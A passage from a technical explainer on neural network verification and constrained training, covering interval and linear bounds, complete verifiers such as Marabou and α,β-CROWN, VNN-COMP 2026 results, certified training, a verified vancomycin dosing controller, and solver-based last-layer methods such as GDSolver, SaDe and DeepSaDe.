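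Lowering the final constant from −0.3 to −0.7 reduces the highest score in the condition region to −0.1, so this corrected controller obeys the rule. The interval bound is 0.7, which is still above zero, so it can't prove this. A bound above zero means only that the method couldn't rule out a violation.

### Tighter lines

To keep the dependence, one can bound each unit by a formula in a and s instead of by a number. Take a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive, between l and u. Its graph lies below the straight line joining its two endpoints, and above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

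$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

For the controller this gives $h_1 \le \tfrac{7}{12}(a+s)$ and $h_2 \ge \alpha(a-s)$. With the original constant of −0.3,

$$f \;\le\; \tfrac{7}{6}(a+s) - \alpha(a-s) - 0.3$$

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 0.2), where it equals 1.1 − 0.8α. Setting α = 0 gives the interval bound again, while α = 1 gives 0.3, the true maximum. The second bound is exact because both lines happen to touch the ReLU graphs at that corner. In a deep network, some gap usually remains between the bound and the true maximum.

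Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can use gradients to search for the best one, and a poor search only makes the bound looser. A poor search for an attack is more serious because it can miss violations and make a bad network look good.

### Dividing the problem

Cutting the region into pieces and bounding each piece separately also closes the gap. If the condition region is cut into n equal strips along a, with n at least 2, the interval bound for the original controller is 0.3 + 1/n, which is 0.8 for two strips, 0.4 for ten and 0.31 for a hundred. For the corrected controller, ten strips lower the bound to exactly 0, which completes the proof. This example needed cuts along only one input, but cutting each of d inputs into ten slices makes $10^d$ pieces.

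The other way is to split on the state of each ReLU. For the corrected controller there are four cases:

- Both units on: f = a + 3s − 1.7, which is at most −0.1.
- Only the second on: f = s − a − 0.7, at most −0.7.
- Both off: f = −0.7.
- Only the first on: this would need a + s ≥ 0.5 with a ≤ s and s ≤ 0.2, which is impossible.

Together the cases cover every input in the region and none of them contains a violation, so the rule holds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, a theoretical paper by Gokavarapu (2025), proves this principle in general and adds that each closed case can come with a certificate that anyone can check. The conditions for the impossible case can be written as a − s ≤ 0, −a − s ≤ −0.5 and s ≤ 0.2. Adding the first, the second and twice the third cancels a and s and leaves 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are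 called a Farkas certificate, which may take a solver to find but can be checked with arithmetic alone.

### Complete verifiers

A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it always proves the rule or finds a counterexample. Marabou, which descends from the solver of Katz and colleagues, looks for an input that satisfies P and breaks C. It first solves the linear constraints as if each ReLU's input and output were unrelated. Then it checks the solution against the ReLUs, repairs any violations, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases when repairs aren't enough. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

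α,β-CROWN starts from bounds instead. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce its developers' description. The α stands for slopes like the one above, which the program tunes by gradient ascent in all layers together. Where the resulting bound is not good enough, it splits cases, and the β part feeds the conditions of each split back into the bound calculation, so that a branch gets a tighter bound than its parent. The work consists mostly of large matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly. For smaller networks it can also hand the problem to a MILP solver.

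One of the competition's benchmarks, which encodes 3-SAT problems as networks, shows why verification is as hard as Katz and colleagues proved. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. No known method is fast for every formula.

The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. The unit max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) then equals 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. Each clause gets one such unit, and the first output is 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out fractional inputs, two more ReLUs per variable compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms. The formula can be satisfied exactly when some input makes the first output at least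 1 and the second at most 0. Because the network has only one hidden layer, a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks with one hidden layer would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that one run of the network is enough to check a counterexample, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

### What size of network verifiers handle

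Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The regular track had 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a rule and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 queries, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool also came first the year before.

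The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 18 queries, some of which let only one pixel change. Its inclusion doesn't mean that the tools solved those queries. The vision transformers had just two or three layers, and their queries allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. The benchmark closest to a rule over a whole domain is cersyve, which covers safety properties of control systems that must hold in every state within fixed limits. Its networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

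Still, verification has progressed. Queries about the aircraft networks, which took Katz and colleagues' generation of tools anywhere from seconds to days, now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. A malware benchmark includes classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. A new version of the standard query language, released in 2026, can describe several networks, or several copies of one, in a single query. This resolves Cordeiro and colleagues' complaint about rules that compare two inputs, such as the one about web workers.

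### Gradient descent on the bound

Interval propagation computes the bound from the weights using only additions, multiplications and maxima, so the bound has a gradient with respect to the weights. Certified training uses gradient descent to lower the bound like any other loss.

Write the controller's last layer as $f = u_1h_1 + u_2h_2 + b$, with the original values 2, −1 and −0.3, and let training change only these three numbers. As long as $u_1$ is positive and $u_2$ negative, the interval bound over the condition region is

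$$U = 0.7\,u_1 + b$$

$U$ starts at 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step lowers $u_1$ by 0.07 and $b$ by 0.1. After eight steps, $u_1 = 1.44$, $b = -1.1$ and $U = -0.092$. The controller now provably refuses all of the infinitely many possible weakly authenticated requests, and the proof did not require a solver.

It has also become too strict. A user with a = 0.5 and s = 0.6 used to score 0.9 and now scores −0.24, so the system turns away someone the rule doesn't cover. The true maximum in the condition region is −0.89, far lower than necessary, because training had to reduce both the actual violation and the slack in the bound. With the linear bound (α fixed at 1), two steps are enough. They give weights of 1.86, −1.16 and −0.5 and a bound of −0.05, and the same user still gets in with a score of 0.62.

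In practice, the bound is one term in the loss, added to the ordinary error, and training is not guaranteed to bring it to zero. Fitting the data may conflict too strongly with lowering the bound, or the network may be too small. If the bound does reach zero, it proves that the network satisfies the rule, which a zero penalty at attacked inputs never does.

Gradient descent can therefore lead to a guarantee, provided that it minimises a sound bound. Ashok and colleagues had found it unclear in 2022 whether it could. Sven Gowal and colleagues had already trained image classifiers on interval bounds in 2018, but their proofs covered only a small cube around each image, and an image outside the training set needed its own check after training.

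### Certificates for noisy systems

For systems with few inputs, the bound can cover the whole domain at once. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training with Hard Constraints* for machines whose motion is partly controlled and partly random, described by stochastic differential equations. They wanted to prove that such a machine has at least a 95 per cent probability of reaching a goal before it enters an unsafe area.

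The proof takes the form of a second function V of the system's state, which a neural network computes. V must satisfy four conditions:

- V ≥ 0 everywhere;
- V ≤ 1 wherever the system may start;
- V ≥ β in the unsafe area;
- outside the goal and the unsafe area, V falls on average as the system moves.

A quantity that starts at 1 or less, never goes below zero and falls on average has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β. The system therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95 per cent when β = 20. The probability comes from the system's random motion, but the four conditions must hold in every state, so they are rules of the "for all x" kind.

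Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute bounds on V, and on its average rate of change, in each cell. Every cell that might break a condition adds to the loss. For example, a cell q in the unsafe region adds $\max(0,\, \beta - \underline V(q))$, where $\underline V(q)$ is the lower bound on V in that cell. Once the total is zero, V is a valid certificate. During training, the program repeatedly splits the worst cells and merges neighbours that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

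They also prove a partial converse. If some set of weights satisfies all the conditions with room to spare, the loss for those weights goes to zero as the cells shrink. The bounds therefore stop being an obstacle once the cells are small enough, though gradient descent still isn't guaranteed to find the weights.

They compared their method with an earlier one by Neustroev and colleagues, which trains on samples and checks the conditions afterwards. The figures are averages over five runs.

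| System | Cells, earlier method | Time, earlier method | Cells, bound training | Time, bound training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 49,306 | 129 s | 9,227 | 423 s |
| Random growth process, 2 dimensions | 92,911 | 54 s | 607 | 14 s |
| Same, 3 dimensions | out of memory | – | 7,319 | 11 min |
| Same, 4 dimensions | not run | – | 61,228 | 71 min |
| Same, 5 dimensions | not run | – | 342,208 | 32 h |

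On the pendulum, the new method used far fewer cells but took more than three times as long, so Kong and colleagues are generous in calling the times "comparable". Its advantage is that it still works in three to five dimensions. However, the last rows show that going from three dimensions to five multiplied the time by nearly 180, which limits how far the method can scale. For larger systems, they use random samples and accept a weaker guarantee.

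The same loss can train the controller together with the certificate, so the controller learns behavior the certificate can prove. This worked in all four cases. The hardest was a simplified model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to go from hovering to forward flight. That case needed 167,411 cells and about 23 hours.

### What certified training costs in accuracy

Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, too many for anyone to cover the whole domain with cells. Making these networks certifiable lowers their accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks, using the seven-layer CNN-7 and a wider version of it. He trained them with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes the loss at attacked inputs with an interval bound on the loss. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. An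 image counts as certified if the verifier proves that no allowed change to its pixels makes the network misclassify it.

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
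| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and networks trained in the ordinary way routinely classify well over 90 per cent of them correctly. Training for protection against changes of 2/255 lowers accuracy by perhaps ten points, and training for protection against changes of 8/255 lowers it by more than a third.

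The wider network in the first pair has a smaller share of certified images, but the timeouts make it hard to tell whether it is worse. If every timed-out image were safe, the wider network's certified share would rise to 74.6 per cent and the narrower network's to 72.6. Ladner and colleagues treat verification time as a bottleneck for the whole field. The 2,994 timeouts in this test would take almost 35 days to run in sequence on one machine.

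### A valid proof can still let people down

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and leave the infection untreated if it is too low. In *Vancomycert* (June 2026), Sirman, Conway and colleagues described a small network that sets a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

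A verifier such as Marabou can reason about one dose but not about an endless series of them. So Sirman and colleagues divided the proof. In their model of the body, a dose raises the concentration in proportion to its size, up to a peak, and then wears off. Writing κ for the peak rise per unit of dose, c for the current concentration and N(x) for the dose the network chooses, the rule for the network is

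$$c + \kappa\, N(x) \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

for every patient x in a stated box. This is linear in the network's inputs and output, so Marabou can handle it. The rest of the argument is a proof by induction, which they checked in Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. If every earlier dose has passed its peak before the next one, what remains of those doses can only decline, so one safe dose after another keeps the patient below the limit. Both parts come from a single specification in Vehicle, the language of the cross-wind example.

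This gives a stronger result than any verifier could alone. It is also a good test of what can go wrong between proving a property of a network and using that network in patient care.

*The inputs may leave the box.* The proof covers only patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white cell count of 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre. Healthy adults often have a white cell count below 7.5 thousand, so a patient who recovers could fall outside the box. The program that simulates the data clips temperatures and cell counts to fixed limits, but real patients' readings aren't clipped. A hospital would at least need a check that calls a doctor whenever a reading falls outside the box.

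*The deployed arithmetic may differ.* Rounding depends on the order of additions. The standard file format for networks does not record that order, and a graphics processor may change it from one run to the next. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building networks with backdoors that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding. The competition's earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a rule while another received credit for "refuting" it. Since 2026 a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly.

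*The solver may be wrong.* Rocq accepts Marabou's part of the vancomycin proof as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation would undermine everything built on it. To prove a "≤" rule, a solver must search for a strict ">" violation, which Marabou cannot express. The workaround was to treat concentrations within 1 per cent of the limit separately and require a dose there small enough to count as zero.

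Such worries are reasonable. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN returned one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94. Vibecheck, which came second, returned none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. Marabou can already produce certificates based on the kind of arithmetic shown above, and researchers have written a separate checker for them that uses exact numbers, which makes checking somewhat slower. The organisers hope to eventually require certificates from all entrants.

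*The rule may not match what people need.* The paper's main theorem, as stated, counts only the controller's doses in the total concentration and omits any drug already in the blood at the start. The same argument would cover that drug too, so the omission looks fixable, but no solver would have detected it. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections by drip because the gut absorbs very little of it.

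Above all, the rule limits only overdoses. A controller that never gave more than a trace of the drug would pass every check but leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they built it only to show that a trained network can satisfy the rule.

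## Letting an integer-programming solver set the last layer

In certified training, gradient descent chooses every weight. GDSolver, from Ashok and colleagues, instead uses a MILP solver to set the weights of the last layer. Other researchers had already tried using a solver to set the weights of the whole network.

### Solvers on their own

The blog post *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* (2018) reports doing so but advises against it. It treats the weights as unknowns in a logical formula and each training picture as a constraint on them. With 40 tiny pictures of cats and aeroplanes, the solver took 35 minutes to find a network that classified 95 per cent of them correctly, and it proved that no other weights could do better on them. Training a network with single-bit weights on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST took seven days. That network classified all 100 training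 digits correctly but only 15 per cent of unseen ones, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

*Training Binarized Neural Networks using MIP and CP* (Toro Icarte, Illanes and colleagues, 2019) used a MILP solver to train networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose units output −1 or 1. The network had to classify every training image correctly. Among the networks that did, the solver searched for either the one with the fewest non-zero weights or the one whose units stayed furthest from the point where their output flips.

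The problem becomes hard to solve as images are added, because a hidden unit's output depends on the image and the solver needs a separate yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit on each image. With two hidden layers of 16 units, 100 images need 3,200 such variables, on top of nearly 13,000 weights. The full MNIST training set of 60,000 images would need 1.9 million. Within a two-hour limit, the better of the two MILP versions found suitable weights for only 26 of 200 problems with hidden layers, and for none with more than 20 images. A constraint-programming solver, which searched for any weights that fit rather than the best ones, found them for 153.

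Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore combined the two solvers. They took the weights from the constraint-programming solver, fixed each hidden unit's output on each image at the value those weights produced, and used the MILP solver to improve the weights. Fixing the outputs rules out some better solutions but removes most of the yes-or-no variables.

The evidence is mixed on whether earlier solver-based training overfitted severely, as Ashok and colleagues say it did, meaning that the networks fitted their training examples but did badly on new ones. With two hidden layers and 100 training images, the best combined method of Toro Icarte and colleagues classified up to 5,612 of 10,000 unseen digits correctly. Gradient descent classified at most 1,563 correctly, even with the learning rate that turned out best. Toro Icarte and colleagues still recommend gradient descent when data are plentiful.

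The solver's objective also affects how well the network does on new data. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2020), in *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, compared several objectives on 100 MNIST images without requiring a perfect fit. Maximising the number of correct answers gave 97.8 per cent accuracy in training and 31.3 per cent on unseen digits. An objective that also rewarded a safety margin gave 100 and 51.1 per cent, and gradient descent gave 70 and 43.1 per cent. So a network that fits its training data perfectly can also do better on new data, but one whose training answers are only just correct tends to do worse.

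To use more data, they also split 25,000 census records into batches of 100, solved each batch separately, averaged the resulting weights, narrowed the range the weights could take, and repeated. The network, which had a single hidden layer of 16 units, predicted who earned over $50,000 about as well as one trained by gradient descent (83.8 against 83.7 per cent). Training took 18,900 seconds, compared with 319 for gradient descent.

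### Freezing everything but the last layer

GDSolver avoids the yes-or-no variables for hidden units by leaving the hidden layers to gradient descent. It works as a loop:

1. Train the whole network by gradient descent until the loss on a separate validation set stops falling.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, run some training examples through the frozen layers, and record the numbers that reach the last layer (the features).
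3. Treat the last layer's weights as unknowns, allow each to move by at most r from its current value, and write down constraints on the outputs.
4. Give the constraints to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, and copy any solution back into the network.
5. If the validation loss is still too high, go back to step 1, up to a set number of rounds.

Since the features are fixed numbers, each output (before any final ReLU) is linear in the unknown weights. For a given last layer, the size of the solver's problem doesn't depend on the number of frozen weights. This is the basis for Ashok and colleagues' claim that GDSolver is the first solver-based method that scales to networks of realistic size. They also say, fairly, that the earlier methods for binary and integer networks don't work on networks with real-valued weights, but *ReLU activated Multi-Layer Neural Networks trained with Mixed Integer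 Linear Programs* (2020) had already trained real-valued networks layer by layer.

The limit r keeps the search small. It also keeps the new weights close to the ones gradient descent found, which Ashok and colleagues expect to reduce overfitting. They say the limit applies to the biases too, but their printed constraints limit only the weights.

### Constraints for predicting numbers

For regression, where the network predicts numbers, the constraints are:

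$$|w_{ji}-\hat w_{ji}|\le r, \qquad o_{tj}=\sum_i w_{ji}h_{ti}+b_j, \qquad |o_{tj}-y_{tj}|<e_{tj}$$

Here $t$ indexes the training examples, $i$ the features and $j$ the outputs. The first constraint keeps each new weight $w_{ji}$ within $r$ of its current value $\hat w_{ji}$. The next defines the output $o_{tj}$ in terms of the weights, the features $h_{ti}$ and the bias $b_j$. The last requires the output's distance from the target $y_{tj}$ to be less than the current error $e_{tj}$.

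The problem has no objective function, so any weights that satisfy the constraints are a solution. If the last layer ends in a ReLU, each output on each example needs a binary variable. Otherwise the problem has no integer variables, and a linear-programming solver can handle it.

Requiring every example to improve can leave the solver with no solution. This happens if the network already predicts one example exactly, because that example's error can't fall below zero. It also happens if the last layer already has the lowest possible total squared error on these examples, because reducing every error would reduce the total.

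With frozen features and no final ReLU, the squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the last layer's parameters. At a true local minimum of the squared error, where every small change makes the loss worse, the last layer is therefore already the best one for its features. This doesn't fit well with Ashok and colleagues' explanation that gradient descent gets stuck in a local minimum while lower points exist elsewhere, and that the solver "tunnels" out of it. In regression, the solver can finish optimizing the last layer if gradient descent hasn't, but it can't rescue a network that is at a true local minimum.

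When the loss is squared error, and only then, a formula gives the best last-layer weights, so finding them doesn't take an integer solver. *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (2025) reports that using this formula during training consistently speeds up regression tasks, including one in quantum chemistry. Its best version also keeps the new weights near the old ones, much as GDSolver's limit r does, which helps most when each batch of data is small.

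### Constraints for choosing a class

For classification the integers are needed. A network with M classes has M outputs and picks the class with the highest one. GDSolver gives each example t a variable $c_t$ that can be 1 only if the network classifies the example correctly, and a variable $s_{tj}$ for each wrong class j. Writing k for the correct class of example t, the problem (along with the limits on the weights) is:

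$$\max \sum_t c_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{tj}=1 \Rightarrow o_{tk}>o_{tj}, \qquad c_t=1 \Rightarrow \sum_{j\neq k}s_{tj}=M-1$$

The variable $s_{tj}$ can be 1 only if the correct class beats class $j$, and $c_t$ can be 1 only if the correct class beats all the others. The solver maximizes the number of $c_t$ equal to 1, and a further constraint keeps that number from falling below its current value.

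"If" is not linear, but there is a standard way to express it in a MILP. The implication for $s_{tj}$ becomes

$$o_{tk}-o_{tj}\ge \varepsilon - K(1-s_{tj})$$

with a tiny ε and a very large K. When $s_{tj}$ is 1, the correct class has to win by at least ε. When it is 0, the right-hand side is so negative that the constraint has no effect.

The solver can directly maximise the number of correct answers, which gradient descent can't do because that number has no slope. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith already maximised this number in *On Training Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, an earlier version of the work described above. Ashok and colleagues cite that paper but wrongly say that all earlier solver-based methods forced the outputs to match the labels on every training example. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith also warned that the winning class might win only narrowly, and GDSolver's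 objective has no margin to prevent this either.

### The 2022 experiments

Ashok and colleagues first tested GDSolver on four known functions: the identity, an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), a degree-four polynomial, and a formula with trigonometric and exponential terms. They compared 10 passes of gradient descent over the data, followed by one use of the solver, with 20 passes of gradient descent alone. The table shows mean squared error on test data, with the best of their four gradient-descent methods as the baseline.

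| Function | Error, 10 rounds | Error, 20 rounds | Error, 10 rounds + solver | Time, 20 rounds | Time, 10 rounds + solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.084 | 0.043 |
| Affine | 16.5 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Polynomial | 93.9 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Formula | 10.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.086 | 0.045 |

On average, GDSolver's reported error was 31.5 per cent lower and it took 48 per cent less time, though the figures in the table give about 32 and 50 per cent. If the times are in seconds, which the table doesn't specify, each run took less than a tenth of a second, so these are very small problems. Gradient descent was not stuck when the solver took over, since another 10 rounds of it cut the error by more than half on every function. The results show that the solver is a quick way to finish training the last layer, but they provide little evidence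 about local minima.

The classification experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and varied the number of training images. Gradient descent ran for a fixed number of rounds. GDSolver ran for at most the same total, split into two halves, with a call to the solver after each half. Each call used 32 training images that the network misclassified. On MNIST, GDSolver reached 96 per cent accuracy with half as many images as the best baseline needed. It also did better than the baselines on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, its advantage was largest with little data, and the baselines eventually caught up as the data increased.

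All the methods used the same number of rounds of gradient descent, but the solver added running time. The gain may also have come simply from focusing on images the network got wrong, since the solver worked only on those and none of the baselines included extra training on them. The experiment doesn't rule out that extra gradient steps on the same 32 images would also have helped.

With ten classes, 32 images require only 320 binary variables, which explains why the solver could handle the problem. But the network initially misclassified all 32 images, so the constraint that the number of correct answers must not fall had no effect. Only the limit r in the solver's problem protected the network's correct answers on other images.

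No independent group seems to have replicated these results. Research on training entire networks with solvers has continued, mostly for networks with very few bits per weight, as in *Multi-Objective Linear Ensembles for Robust and Sparse Training of Few-Bit Neural Networks* (2022). The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) says there is still considerable room for practical improvement in this area.

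GDSolver's constraints include no security or reliability rules, so its guarantees cover only the examples given to the solver. It guarantees a smaller error on each of those examples in regression, and at least as many correct answers as before in classification.

### Adding a rule

Adding a rule to such a problem is easy, as *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out for further constraints in general. Take the access controller, with its first layer frozen and its last layer written as $f = u_1h_1+u_2h_2+b$. The rule says that f must not be positive when s ≤ 0.2. Pick an input in the condition region, say (1, 0.2), and compute its features, $h_1$ = 0.7 and $h_2$ = 0.8. The rule at that input is then one linear constraint, or row:

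$$0.7u_1+0.8u_2+b\le 0$$

Each sampled input adds one such row. The condition s ≤ 0.2 doesn't need a row, since it only determines which inputs to sample. The rows are hard constraints, and the solver gets as many labels right as it can while satisfying them.

At the controller's current values of 2, −1 and −0.3, the left-hand side is 0.3, so the solver has to change at least one of them. If all three may move by the same amount, the smallest change that works is 0.12, which gives 1.88, −1.12 and −0.42. The user with a = 0.5 and s = 0.6, whom interval-based training had locked out, still gets in with a score of 0.71. If the limit is only 0.1, the solver reports that no solution exists. This rules out only weights that close to the current ones, since the network can still satisfy the rule with a larger change.

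One advantage of the solver over a penalty is that any solution it returns satisfies the rule at every sampled input (up to numerical tolerance), however much accuracy is lost, with no λ to tune. But the next round of gradient descent can break the rule again, so training has to end with the solver.

Researchers were already enforcing rules this way in 2021 to repair networks after training. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a linear program can find the smallest change to one layer that corrects a network on a finite list of inputs. (For layers before the last, this relies on a modified network in which the change does not affect which ReLUs are on.) *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) is closer to what GDSolver would need. It changes one layer to satisfy a rule at sampled inputs while keeping the error on the data small. Because the error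 is squared, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, not a MILP. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) uses the same kind of program for assistive robotic devices.

### Rows that change nothing

Now suppose the sample contains only the three weakly authenticated requests from the discussion of penalties, (0.5, 0.1), (0.9, 0) and (0.7, 0.1). Their rows are:

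$$0.1u_1+0.4u_2+b\le 0, \qquad 0.4u_1+0.9u_2+b\le 0, \qquad 0.3u_1+0.6u_2+b\le 0$$

The controller already refuses all three requests, so the current weights satisfy the rows. If the labels don't require a change either, the solver can return the same weights and leave the violation at (1, 0.2) in place, as DL2's penalty did.

The solver can even make the network break the rule more often. Suppose the training data include a user with a = 0.3 and s = 0.3 whom the system should admit. The rule doesn't cover this user, and the controller currently refuses the request with a score of −0.1. The solver can fix that by raising b from −0.3 to −0.15, which brings the score to 0.05. The three rows still hold, at −0.35, −0.25 and −0.15, so this is an exact solution to the problem the solver was given. But the score at (1, 0.2) rises from 0.3 to 0.45, and the share of the condition region that breaks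 the rule grows from 7.5 to 16.9 per cent.

More random rows make it less likely that a large violation goes unnoticed, and under suitable assumptions we can bound that likelihood. But they don't prove that the network obeys the rule on every input. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) distinguishes "point-wise repair", which corrects a network on listed inputs, from "area repair", which makes it obey a rule throughout a region.

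For the access controller, the rule holds for every input if the rows hold at seven points. The first layer is frozen, so changing the last layer doesn't move the creases in f, where a unit switches on or off. The creases cut the condition region into three flat pieces. The highest score on each piece is at a corner, and the three pieces have seven corners between them: (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.2). The weights 1.88, −1.12 and −0.42 satisfy the rows at all seven, so the single row at (1, 0.2) happened to be enough to produce a network that obeys the rule everywhere.

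The number of corners grows far too quickly for this to work on large networks. A box with d inputs has $2^d$ corners before any crease cuts it, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

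## Letting a logic solver set the last layer for all inputs at once

An SMT solver can cover every input without a list of corners because it accepts formulas that contain "for all". If its algebraic methods are strong enough, it replaces such a formula with a condition on the weights alone.

Take a version of the access controller with no hidden layer, f = w₁a + w₂s + b. The highest score in the condition region, where s ≤ 0.2, is b, plus w₁ if w₁ is positive, plus 0.2w₂ if w₂ is positive. So the rule holds exactly when

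$$\max(w_1,0)+0.2\max(w_2,0)+b\le 0$$

Quantifier elimination removes the inputs from the formula. The solver then needs no sample of inputs, and any weights it returns satisfy the rule throughout the region.

### SaDe: linear models

*SaDe* (short for "satisfiability descent"; Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021) builds a training method for linear models on this step. It treats training as a MaxSMT problem, with the rule as a hard constraint and the fit to the data expressed as soft constraints. If the label is a number y, a soft constraint is y − e ≤ f(x) ≤ y + e for some tolerated error e. If the label is yes or no, the constraint is f(x) > τ for "yes" and f(x) < −τ for "no", for some threshold τ. Each example gets several soft constraints with different thresholds, so the number of unmet constraints works as a coarse loss. For example, a "yes" example that scores 1.5 meets the thresholds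 0 and 1 but misses 2.

Goyal and colleagues use Z3, a popular SMT solver. Z3's own MaxSMT routines don't support "for all" over real numbers, but its basic solver does, so they wrote a MaxSMT procedure on top of that. The procedure first tries to satisfy every constraint at once. If that is impossible, it finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints, allows one of them to fail, and tries again.

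On a whole data set this became far too slow beyond a few dozen examples. SaDe therefore works in batches of five and searches only near the current weights ŵ. If g is the gradient of the ordinary loss, each weight may move by at most α, and only in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \in \text{the box between } \hat w \text{ and } \hat w-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$$

Gradient descent would take one particular step into this box. SaDe instead has the solver search the box for a point that satisfies the rule and as many soft constraints as possible. If no point in the box satisfies the rule, or if Z3 doesn't find one within five seconds, SaDe reverses the direction and goes on to the next batch. Every set of weights it accepts satisfies the rule, and at the end it returns the accepted set with the lowest loss.

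Goyal and colleagues compared SaDe with penalties on three tasks: predicting household expenses, classifying songs by genre and approving loans. To test the rule beyond the data, they used the solver to search for a counterexample near each training example, changing each feature by at most 0.1 after scaling it to run from 0 to 1. Models trained with a penalty had counterexamples near 77.5 per cent of the households, 8.9 per cent of the songs and none of the loan applicants. Models trained with SaDe had none. Predictive performance did not differ significantly, but training with SaDe took between 1.6 and 27 times as long.

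A much simpler method did as well as SaDe on the songs and the loans. It trains the network without the rule, then replaces any prediction that breaks the rule with the highest-scoring class the rule allows. Goyal and colleagues concede that SaDe has no advantage there, but they argue that such a repair isn't always obvious. If a household's predicted expenses exceed its income, there are many ways to cut them, and a cut that satisfies one rule may break another.

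### Carrying the rule to the last layer

Z3 can't solve the formulas that arise when the unknown weights include those of hidden layers. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) therefore gives the solver only the last layer, as GDSolver does. Unlike GDSolver, whose constraints concern particular examples, DeepSaDe enforces rules about every input. Because the solver sets only the last layer, each rule has to be restated as a rule about every set of features that could reach that layer.

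DeepSaDe gets there with two changes. Interval propagation carries the limits of the domain through the hidden layers and yields a "latent box", which contains the features of every input in the domain. The other change concerns the condition P, which is a statement about inputs that the last layer never receives. Skip connections, which are links that bypass the layers in between, copy the inputs named in P unchanged to the last hidden layer. Writing z for the features, W for the last layer's weights and b for its biases, the solver's version of the rule is

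$$\forall z \in \text{latent box}:\; P(z)\Rightarrow C(Wz+b)$$

If this formula holds, the network satisfies the original rule. Any input x in the domain that satisfies P has features z in the latent box, because the limits are sound. The copied features have the same values in z as in x, so P(z) also holds. The formula then implies C(Wz + b), and Wz + b is the network's output for x.

The solver can reject a last layer that would satisfy the rule for every input. The latent box also contains combinations of features that no input produces, and the last layer must satisfy the rule at those too.

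For the access controller, copy s to the last layer and give it a weight w₃:

$$f = w_1h_1+w_2h_2+w_3s+b$$

Over the full unit square, h₁ runs from 0 to 1.5, h₂ from 0 to 1 and s from 0 to 1. When s ≤ 0.2, and with w₁ and w₃ non-negative and w₂ non-positive, the highest possible score in the latent box has h₁ = 1.5, h₂ = 0 and s = 0.2. The rule becomes

$$1.5w_1+0.2w_3+b\le 0$$

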